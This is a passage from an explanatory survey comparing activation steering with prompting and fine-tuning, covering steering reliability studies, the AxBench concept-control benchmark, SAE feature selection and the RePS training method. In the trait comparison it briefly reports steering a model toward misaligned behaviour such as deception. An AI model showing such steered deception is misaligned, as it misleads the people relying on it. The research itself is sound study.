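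### Effects that vary between inputs

An average can also hide what steering does to individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the resulting values of m. They call the line's slope, the change in m per unit of strength, steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model the wrong way.

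The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had negative slopes. A steering vector can still look effective on average in such a dataset. For example, if 55 per cent of the inputs had a slope of 2 and the rest had a slope of −1, the average would be 0.65.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they computed each vector, but some datasets were still easier to steer when the desired answer was "A" and others when it was "B". The same happened with "Yes" and "No". Correcting for a model's ordinary preference for one letter would not remove this bias, because the bias is in how far steering moves the answer. These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

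When Tan and colleagues repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets that steered worst, they almost always found the same layer, so a badly chosen layer probably does not explain the poor steering. Steering also tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769, which suggests that the trait and its examples matter more than the model.

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors after adding instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked under the original prompt mostly still worked, but they carried over somewhat less well when the new instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. This is a drawback because people often want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

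Rewording the examples does not solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of vectors computed from several types of prompt. Depending on the type, steering moved between 29 and 43 per cent of all inputs the wrong way, and around half in the six datasets that steered worst. *Where to Steer* (2026) describes a method that chooses the layer separately for each input. It reports that the method compared well with steering at a fixed layer in free-text tests of truthfulness and safety, with little change in fluency or coherence.

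Tan and colleagues did not run the same test on prompting or fine-tuning. A prompt can also backfire on some inputs, so their figures show that steering is unreliable but not that it is less reliable than the alternatives.

### Fifty behaviours in free text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in free text. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with difference-in-means vectors at strengths from 1 to 20, following a method from earlier work on persona vectors. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait, how coherent it was and how relevant it was to the question. They list fine-tuning among their methods but give no results for it.

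As the steering strength increased, the trait score rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout. Presumably, a strong vector pushes the activations so far outside their usual range that the text becomes incoherent and no longer expresses the trait. Li and colleagues found a similar curve for their main truthfulness score. In a test on a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be applied at greater strengths before quality collapsed.

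The table gives the average trait scores for four of the five groups of behaviours, with prompting on the same model.

| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth group, style and formatting, were mixed. Steering produced double spacing well, for instance, but often did worse than a prompt at producing capital letters.

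Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. This is plausible, because a prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use information about her from its training, whereas a fixed vector may capture little more than a speaking style.

However, their own search over steering strengths gives a different order. Stock characters and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures steer worst in both analyses, but the rest of the ranking is hard to trust.

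Steered answers also had an average relevance of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for prompting on the two models tested. Coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. These averages cover all trials and may include steering strengths that nobody would use in practice, so they could overstate how much a well-chosen strength reduces relevance and coherence.

### Predicting which traits will steer well

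Bas and Novak found no relation between how well a trait steers and how clearly the model's activations separate examples with the trait from examples without it. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the trait score under steering was −0.045, so separation did not predict whether a vector would work.

Two other studies found the opposite. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured separation as a ratio of signal to noise:

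SNR = ‖μ‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

Here μ is the difference in means, and the denominator is the sum of the two classes' activation variances. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they measured as a slope, as Tan and colleagues did. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found on 36 datasets that steering was more reliable when the two classes were well separated along the steering vector.

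The disagreement may come from what each study measured. Two classes whose averages differ by 2 are easy to tell apart if each has a standard deviation of 0.5, but hard if it is 5. The signal-to-noise ratio accounts for this spread, but Bas and Novak used only the gap between the averages, and their paper is unclear about whether that gap was in activations or in the trait scores of the example texts. They also compared the gap with the final trait score rather than the change steering caused, so a trait the model already showed would get a high score even if the vector did nothing.

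Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known direction for the trait. The signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered that direction (rank correlation 0.91), so poor separation may indicate that the vector is a poor estimate of the trait's direction. They caution that their results on real models are only correlations and that they tested only lettered answers. Braun's datasets also had two fixed answers per question, so it remains unclear whether good separation predicts how a steered model will write its own answers.

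## A large benchmark of concept control: AxBench

The trait tests covered at most fifty behaviours, and most compared steering with only one or two alternatives. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared prompting, three kinds of fine-tuning and eight kinds of steering on hundreds of concepts. The benchmark measures concept control, which means making a model include a named concept in its answers while it still answers the question fluently. Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and nearly all the steering methods did far worse.

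### How the test works

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and the website Neuronpedia hosts short machine-written descriptions of many of these SAEs' features. Wu and colleagues drew 500 descriptions for each of four sites in two small chat models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion. They chose these models and layers largely because SAEs were available for them.

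A language model wrote the 144 training examples for each concept. Yang and colleagues, who reuse AxBench's templates, print the prompt for the half that contains the concept. In it, the model is told to include the concept even if the response doesn't quite make sense. The prompting method uses no examples. A language model uses the concept's description to write an instruction, which is placed before the user's request. The template for this step also calls for including the concept even where it seems out of place.

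The test uses ten requests per concept from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions like those people give a chat assistant. The model writes up to 128 tokens in reply to each. Five of the ten requests are used only to choose among the 14 steering strengths, so each method has 2,500 scored answers at each site, all from the other five.

Wu and colleagues set the steering strength α relative to the concept's natural range. They score each token in a separate set of texts along the steering vector, then multiply the highest score by a factor to get α. A factor of 1 adds as much of the vector as the strongest natural example contains. Yang and colleagues list factors from 0.2 to 5 for the same methods.

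Each of the 14 steering strengths is judged on only five answers, so the chosen one will sometimes be mediocre. The steering scores are therefore probably a little lower than careful tuning would produce.

### The score

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept is present (C), whether the answer relates to the instruction (I) and whether the text is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

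O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated (2, 1, 1) has O = 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, slightly less than its ordinary average of 1.33. If any rating is zero, O is zero. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a pancake recipe. A fluent essay about the bridge that never mentions pancakes is rated (2, 0, 2), which averages 1.33 but scores 0. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0.

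An answer with no zero rating can score only 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. If a method averages 0.4, then between 20 and 40 per cent of its answers scored above zero, because each of those answers contributed at least 1 and at most 2.

The instruction rating is more lenient than its name suggests. Under the judge's prompt, which Yang and colleagues also print, the rating depends only on whether the answer is on the topic of the instruction, not on how informative it is. For example, a pancake recipe with the wrong quantities could get full marks.

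### The steering results

The table gives the average overall score at each site and a win rate, which is the percentage of concepts on which a method beat ordinary SAE steering, with ties counted as half a win. Because of limited resources, Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning only on the smaller model and only for the first 20 concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
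|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 | 88.8 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0 |

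The paper's text gives higher win rates than the table for two methods, 88.0 for ReFT-r1 and 61.6 for the difference in means. Only the table's figures agree with the paper's site-by-site results.

The difference in means averaged 0.239, so at least 76 per cent of its answers must have scored zero, which means they failed completely on the concept, the instruction or fluency. For SAE steering, the share was at least 83 per cent. For prompting, it was somewhere between 11 and 55 per cent.

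Simple steering fails so often partly because the usable range of strengths is narrow. Raising the strength lowered the instruction rating for every steering method. The concept rating rose with strength at later layers, but rose and then fell at earlier ones. For many concepts, there may be no strength at which the answer includes the concept and still addresses the question. ReFT-r1 had the best trade-off, with the highest concept rating at any given instruction rating.

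### A vector trained to detect and to steer

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 together with the benchmark. It is a form of representation fine-tuning cut down to a single vector w of length one, which serves both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. For each token i in a passage, with activation hᵢ, the method computes a detection score

aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ · w)

It then averages the k largest scores in the passage, calls the result m, and adds mw to the activation of every token. Training adjusts w to minimise

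−log P(y | x, with mw added) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

Here x is the instruction, y is the example response and λ is the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective. The second pushes most tokens' scores towards zero, so that only a few tokens register the concept. If a five-token passage has scores of 0, 4, 1, 6 and 0 and k is 2, then m is 5 and the penalty is λ × 1. Yang and colleagues use k = 8 and λ = 0.005.

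Because m comes from the detection scores, w can change the text during training only if it also detects something in the passage. After training, the researcher discards m and adds αw with α fixed, as with any other steering vector.

ReFT-r1 and the difference in means therefore make the same kind of change at the same layer, and both learn from the same pool of examples, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 and the difference in means 0.239. Training the vector closed about four fifths of the gap between the difference in means and LoRA. Much of the apparent weakness of activation steering thus comes from using the difference in means to find the vector.

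Training doesn't guarantee a good vector, though. Wu and colleagues also tested a "supervised steering vector", which learns from the text objective without the detection part, and it scored 0.026, the lowest of all. They suggest that learning detection and steering together may be the key to progress. That is possible, but ReFT-r1 also keeps its vector at length one and the supervised steering vector does not, so the failure could have more to do with setting the strength than with the missing detection term.

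### What the averages hide

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, both averaged 0.71. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting rose to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77. This is probably because larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting directly but helps a vector or a small trained change much less. If so, the gap should be even wider on today's much larger models, but two models from one family are weak evidence of a trend.

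LoRA averaged 0.59 on the 9B model, slightly below its 0.64 on the smaller one. More capacity shouldn't make fine-tuning worse at this task, so LoRA's settings may have been poorly suited to the 9B model. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately, but LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate, so poor settings are hard to rule out. The different concept lists could also account for some of the drop.

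LoReFT, the best of the trained methods in AxBench, is a form of representation fine-tuning, so it changes activations and not weights. Wu and colleagues count it among the fine-tuning baselines, which is reasonable, since researchers train it on examples in the same way as LoRA. But in a comparison between changing activations and changing weights, LoReFT belongs with the activation methods. It beat LoRA at all four sites, scored higher than every other method that changed the weights, and was level with prompting on the small model.

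Even a single vector can match LoRA at the right layer. At layer 20 of the 9B model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and LoRA scored 0.602. At layer 10 of the 2B model, the two were nearly equal. ReFT-r1 fell behind at the later layer of each model, which lowered its four-site average. In practice, someone using a steering vector would try several layers and keep the best. Comparing the methods only at these layers somewhat favors ReFT-r1, because the layers were chosen after the results were known. But ReFT-r1 also makes a much smaller change. In the settings that Yang and colleagues list for the 2B and 9B models, LoRA and LoReFT both have rank 4 and act at four layers, while ReFT-r1 adds one vector at one layer.

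The score for full fine-tuning is too uncertain to rank it against LoRA. It is based on only about 100 answers per site, from five requests for each of 20 concepts. If half of the answers scored zero and the other half about 1.4, the standard error would be around 0.07. Full fine-tuning matched LoRA at layer 10 and scored 0.073 higher at layer 20, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even with these qualifications, the difference in means, which most of the trait experiments used, performed poorly. Its best score at any site was 0.322, well below LoRA's worst.

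### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

AxBench also tests how well each method distinguishes passages that contain a concept from passages that don't. A steering vector can be used for this by taking its dot product with each token's activation, as in ReFT-r1's detection score, and averaging over the passage. The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The methods rank quite differently on this test than on steering.

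| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE, feature with the best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A linear probe is a classifier trained to recognise the concept from the activations. The first three methods detect concepts about equally well, with no statistically significant differences, but their steering scores range from 0.098 to 0.543.

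The two SAE rows are close to a controlled experiment, because both methods steer with a feature from the same SAE and differ only in which feature they use. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature that best separated the training examples, instead of the one whose description supplied the concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

For example, suppose a layer has just two activations. The first is the concept's signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the signal, so the direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly. But the concept affects only the first activation, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second activation, which is useful for cancelling noise in detection but has nothing to do with the concept and may matter for something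 else.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this idea on three chat models of 8 to 12 billion weights. If the activations with and without a concept have the same spread, and that spread is roughly bell-shaped, the best linear detector is Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within each class (how the activations vary together among examples of the same kind). They then considered a whole family of directions:

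w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ μ

Here I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects the direction strongly for the noise, as in the ideal detector. As λ grows, the correction weakens and the direction approaches the plain difference in means. The researchers measured how well each direction detected truthfulness and sentiment and how strongly it steered them. They scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that no direction could score better just because it was applied more strongly.

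In all six combinations of model and concept, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. When they repeated the test at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases. This fits the AxBench results, where the difference in means steered better than the probe although both detected equally well. The fit is loose because Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from the formula and did not train probes. The difference in means was also not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly, although this gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

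At least one other experiment reverses the order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.1 8B between conflicting instructions, such as one asking for JSON and one for plain text. A difference-in-means direction gave the strongest separation, but steering with it scored only 0.156 on the study's main measure, while the average of four trained probes scored 0.530. Good detection therefore doesn't identify the best steering vector, and the difference in means isn't a safe default either, so vectors have to be tested by steering with them.

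### How far the result extends

Both Gemma models are instruction-tuned, so they have already been trained extensively to follow prompts. Each AxBench request can be stated in one sentence, and the prompt's author receives a request that closely matches what the judge rewards. The steering vector is computed from only 144 examples, while prompting draws on all of that earlier training. This explains why prompting wins, but the comparison is still fair for anyone who wants to control a chat model, because the model already comes with instruction training. The result is limited to models that follow instructions. It has little bearing on the maze agent, which can't read a prompt, or on cases where the instruction might be ignored or overridden.

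The concepts are also narrow. They are mostly topics, and a model can bring up a topic without any change in its beliefs, preferences or goals. In a summary for non-specialists, Wu and colleagues describe steering as getting a model to talk about or avoid a chosen topic, but the original benchmark tested only whether a method could get a model to talk about one. They later added tests of suppression. A high score on AxBench therefore doesn't show that a method could make a model more honest, let alone give an agent a new goal.

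Other benchmarks test broader targets. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, cover language features, sentiment and personality, each at three levels from a general aim to its concrete form in the text. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, asked steered models to judge which things are alike, either by size or by kind. Prompting again did best, in both accuracy and agreement with people, so its advantage isn't confined to mentioning topics. But judging by size instead of kind also fits in a short instruction, which leaves open how the methods compare on a change that nobody can put into words.

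Another worry is that a language model grades the answers. Wu and colleagues checked the judge against five people, who each rated 30 steered answers from six methods on the 9B model. The people's ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's, so much of the disagreement comes from the people themselves. If the raters' errors are independent, these figures imply that one person's rating correlates at about 0.75 with an ideal, error-free rating, and the judge's at about 0.77. The judge would then be roughly as good as one human rater, which is poor for grading a single answer but adequate for an average over 2,500 of them, as long as its errors are random.

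Systematic errors would not average out. *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering research often uses the same model to generate texts and to grade them, and that such a judge might favour text that resembles its own. In AxBench, this should mainly help the methods that learn to imitate the training examples, such as LoRA and LoReFT. Prompting beat them anyway, so this bias probably doesn't explain the overall order. *MetaSteer* also checked 50 answers, half of them from AxBench, and found that agreement between GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

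The judge's reliability may also depend on the concept. In a check of 432 answers, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* reports that its judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.95 for the most concrete targets and about 0.83 for the broader ones. If the same is true of AxBench, its narrow topics are easy to grade, but the same judging method would be less reliable for traits such as honesty.

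The most serious doubt about the SAE result comes from Wu and colleagues themselves, who note that the automated pipeline that writes the feature descriptions tends to describe particular words and miss higher-level abstractions. In the detection test, a classifier that only counted words, without access to the model's activations, scored 0.914, nearly as high as the best methods, which suggests that the concepts are fairly shallow. Wu and colleagues point out that such a classifier exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text, so not all of this score reflects the concepts.

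A shallow description hurts SAE steering more than it hurts the other methods. If a feature responds to a wider pattern but its description mentions only one word, the judge checks for that word, while steering with the feature may produce something else. The other methods avoid this mismatch because their examples or prompts come from the description. Wu and colleagues concede that the poor SAE scores are at least partly due to these descriptions, and they expect that better descriptions might help.

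AxBench also used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to steer the instruction-tuned version, because no others were available for it. This mismatch probably matters less, since SAE steering averaged 0.16 on that model and 0.17 on the larger one, which did not need the substitution.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the original test underestimated SAEs, and report that SAEs score close to LoRA when the features are selected and labelled with a supervised method. Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap between steering vectors and prompting with a better training objective, described in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*.

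## Later runs of the same test with better chosen and better trained vectors

In AxBench, prompting beat steering by a wide margin, but many of the steering vectors were poorly chosen or untrained. Since 2025, several teams have repeated the test or built similar ones with more carefully chosen or trained vectors. Steering scores rose substantially, and the best trained methods overtook prompting on the smallest model, but prompting still leads on larger models.

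### Choosing features by what they make the model write

The AxBench team took each concept from the description of an SAE feature and steered with that feature. These descriptions are based mostly on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this is the wrong evidence for choosing a steering feature, because a feature that detects something in the input doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

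One of their examples is a feature in layer 8 that is active on the word "primary". When they steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if completing the phrase "primary school". By contrast, a feature in layer 22 promotes forms of the word "hair", although it is most active on other tokens. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

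To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues compute an output score. They first project the feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary, which gives every token a logit, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. Then they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", while greatly increasing the feature's activation. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest as the next token and calculate

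P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here r is the token's rank, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature increased minus P without the increase. In a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the tenth-ranked token has a first factor of 0.99996, so for highly ranked tokens the score is almost the same as the change in probability. Computing the score takes about one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

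Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B and dropped the features with low output scores.

| SAE features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement, comparing the last row of the table with the first. But the scores had already risen in their unfiltered rerun, which accounts for about three quarters of the gain at layer 31. To explain this rise, they suggest that they may have drawn different instructions or that the judge's ratings are unstable. Compared with the rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

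The filter also removes a concept from the average if the concept's only feature has a low output score. At layer 20, the features that pass the strictest filter average 0.546, and all features together average 0.293. If the filter kept half of the features, the dropped ones would average 0.04. Filtering does not help someone who wants to steer towards one of the removed concepts.

The filtered scores are hard to compare with those of other methods because they leave out some concepts. At layer 31, the best filtered score (0.470) exceeds the 0.401 that AxBench reported for ReFT-r1, its single vector trained to detect and steer. But ReFT-r1's score covers all 500 concepts at that layer, including those the filter would have removed. A fair comparison would score both methods on the remaining concepts, which may well be easier for every method. Even with this likely advantage, the filtered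 features scored below LoRA (0.580) and far below prompting (1.072).

### Labelling features from tagged posts

Instead of dropping concepts, a researcher can give the features better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people ask questions and tag them by topic, and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a particular tag. They count a feature as predicting the tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and they score the match as

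F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the feature correctly matches to the tag, FP is the number it matches wrongly, and FN is the number it misses. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, their settings weight a false match about ten times as heavily as a miss. This favours features that are active throughout posts about a topic and rarely elsewhere. They then required at least 50 posts per tag, removed features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

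On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as high as AxBench's LoRA, but still below prompting. In one example of a good score, the model was steered toward the concept of alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It replied "Bonsoir" and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not train LoRA on their own concepts, which weakens their comparison with LoRA. Their concepts are short tags such as "baseball". Prompting scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's descriptions, so the tags are probably easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also used different layers (17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31) and different SAEs.

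Jørgensen and Hansen's method of choosing steering strengths may differ less from AxBench's than they suggest. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, while they chose one for each. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, which shares four authors with AxBench, reports that AxBench also chose a strength for each concept, and this is more likely to be right. Jørgensen and Hansen did choose more carefully, using 20 instructions per concept instead of ten and repeatedly splitting them between choosing the strength and scoring.

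However, more careful tuning does not seem to explain their gain. On 100 random features with the original descriptions, their procedure gave scores largely consistent with AxBench's. The features their pipeline selected steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so the gain came partly from better features and not only from easier labels.

Their results also cast some doubt on the importance of the output score. Leaving it out of the pipeline reduced performance only modestly, so evidence from the input was nearly enough to find useful features. Perhaps a feature that stays active across a whole post represents the topic, while one that is active on a single word only detects that word. The method may not carry over to other models, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

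### One concept, tuned with care

Averages over hundreds of concepts do not show how well steering can work when it is carefully tuned for a single concept. In May 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude with one SAE feature strengthened, which made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every answer. A later replication tried to do the same with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B, using a feature in layer 15 and judging the answers much as AxBench does.

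Finding a strength that worked was hard. At a strength of 8, the model described itself as a large metal structure when asked who it was, but there was no obvious effect when it was asked for business ideas. At 11, it mentioned the Eiffel Tower in its business ideas but responded with repetitive gibberish when asked who it was. So even a strength chosen separately for each concept can be too weak for some requests and too strong for others.

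The best setting from a sweep of steering strengths scored 0.44 on 400 new instructions, compared with 1.67 for a system prompt that told the model always to mention the tower. The steered answers included the concept fairly often, with an average concept rating of 1.03 out of 2. Their main weakness was fluency, which averaged 0.78 compared with 1.55 for prompting, largely because the answers were repetitive. Fixing the feature's activation at a set value, rather than adding to it, made the tower appear more often, and penalizing repeated words improved fluency. Steering with up to eight features at once helped only slightly. Steering still fell well short of the prompt, though the test covered only one concept on one model.

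### Training a vector on pairs of replies

The larger gains came from training. AxBench's trained methods learned to imitate example replies that contained the concept. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu and colleagues introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which uses pairs of replies to train the vector to make the model favour one reply over the other.

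Each concept has 72 instructions. Each instruction x is paired with an ordinary reply y and a reply yᶜ that incorporates the concept. For the instruction "What is a fixed asset in finance?" and a concept about biochemical compounds, y is a textbook definition and yᶜ compares fixed assets to proteins and enzymes. Both replies answer the same question, so they differ mainly in whether they include the concept.

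The first half of the objective teaches the vector to add the concept. The model runs with the vector added to its activations, and training increases

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, steered)

The first term grows when the steered model finds the concept reply more probable, and the second grows when it finds the ordinary reply less probable. Dividing by the lengths |yᶜ| and |y| stops longer replies from counting more. The factor β⁺ gives extra weight to concept replies that the unsteered model finds unlikely:

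β⁺ = max(log p(y | x) − log p(yᶜ | x), 1)

If the unsteered model gives the ordinary reply a log-probability of −20 and the concept reply −50, β⁺ is 30, so raising the concept reply's log-probability per token changes Δ⁺ 30 times as much as lowering the ordinary reply's by the same amount.

RePS deliberately departs from BiPO, an earlier method that also trains on pairs but measures each reply's probability relative to the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues argue that this comparison holds the steered model close to the original. That is useful for mild adjustments, but the original model would not write a finance answer full of references to enzymes. RePS is called "reference-free" because it drops the comparison, although it still uses the unsteered model to set the weights.

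The second half teaches the same vector to remove the concept. Instead of adding w, the model deletes whatever part of the activation points along w:

h → h − (max(0, h · w)/‖w‖²) w

For example, if w = (2, 0) and h = (3, 1), then h · w = 6 and ‖w‖² = 4, so the model subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) and is left with (0, 1). An activation of (−3, 1) points away from the concept and stays as it is. With the concept deleted, the ordinary reply should be the more probable one, so training increases

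Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x, deleted) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, deleted)

The weight β⁻ mirrors β⁺ and is usually 1, because the unsteered model already prefers the ordinary reply. The full training loss is

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as either difference grows.

Wu and colleagues also vary the steering strength at random during training. On the Gemma-2 models, they draw it from ten values between 2 and 20, so the vector has to work over a range of strengths. Multiplying the vector by the strength also brings its effect up to the scale of the activations, which grow larger in later layers. Without this multiplication, scores varied much more between tuning runs.

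The same objective can train other kinds of intervention. For LoRA and LoReFT, Wu and colleagues use a negative strength instead of the deletion step.

### Scores from 2 to 27 billion weights

The comparison covers the two Gemma-2 models from AxBench and two newer models from Google, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B. In the table, "imitation" means the ordinary objective of making the concept reply more probable. Wu and colleagues used random strengths for this objective too.

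| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Single vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Single vector, imitation | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoRA, imitation | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |

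We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much of steering's deficit came from poor vectors. At layer 20 of the 9B model, the difference in means had scored 0.322 and prompting 1.075. A single vector trained with RePS, which makes the same kind of change at the same layer, scored 0.892, closing about three quarters of the gap. At layer 31, it closed about half. On the 2B model, it closed about three quarters of the gap at layer 20 and scored higher than prompting at layer 10.

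Most of this improvement doesn't depend on the pairs of replies. Averaged over the four Gemma-2 sites, the vector scores 0.65 with imitation and 0.72 with RePS. AxBench's "supervised steering vector", which also learned by imitation, averaged 0.026. Neither vector had separate detection training, which suggests that the later one did better because of the random strengths and more thorough tuning. On the two larger models, RePS scores 0.011 and 0.041 higher than imitation. These gaps could be noise, because repeated runs with the same settings differed by up to 0.05.

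The old training examples also put trained vectors at a disadvantage. AxBench sorted its concepts into text, code and mathematics, and took its training instructions for mathematical concepts from mathematics problems, but its test instructions for all three were general requests. A trained vector therefore had to work on a different kind of request from those used in training, which was not a problem for prompts. Wu and colleagues removed this mismatch for the Gemma-3 models.

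They also allowed replies of 768 tokens instead of 128 on those models, because prompting did best at that length, and tested only 100 concepts. The jump in scores from 9B to 12B therefore cannot be attributed to model size alone, and it is safer to compare methods within each model. The RePS vector reached 83 per cent of the prompting score on both the 9B model (at layer 20) and the 12B model, and 82 per cent on the 27B model. Prompting's relative lead therefore did not grow with model size over this range, although the first AxBench results had suggested it might.

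The comparison with LoRA is less certain. On the larger models, a single vector at one layer beat LoRA, which made larger changes at four layers. A more flexible method should not do so much worse if both are well tuned. On the 9B model, retuned LoRA trained by imitation scored 0.578 and 0.549, slightly below the 0.602 and 0.580 that AxBench had already reported, so the search probably missed good settings. On the 27B model, LoRA trained with RePS did best at the lowest learning rate in the search, so a still lower one might have been better. LoReFT, which had been the best trained method in AxBench, fell to 0.436 on the 27B model with RePS.

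Prompting's Gemma-2 scores are the same as in AxBench, while every trained method was tuned over 72 settings. A similar search over prompt wordings might also have improved prompting's scores and widened its lead.

### Suppressing a concept

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the vectors could keep a concept out of an answer. They rewrote the requests to invite the concept, steered with a negative strength, and reversed the concept rating so that an answer without the concept received 2. The prompting baseline was a system prompt telling the model to avoid the concept.

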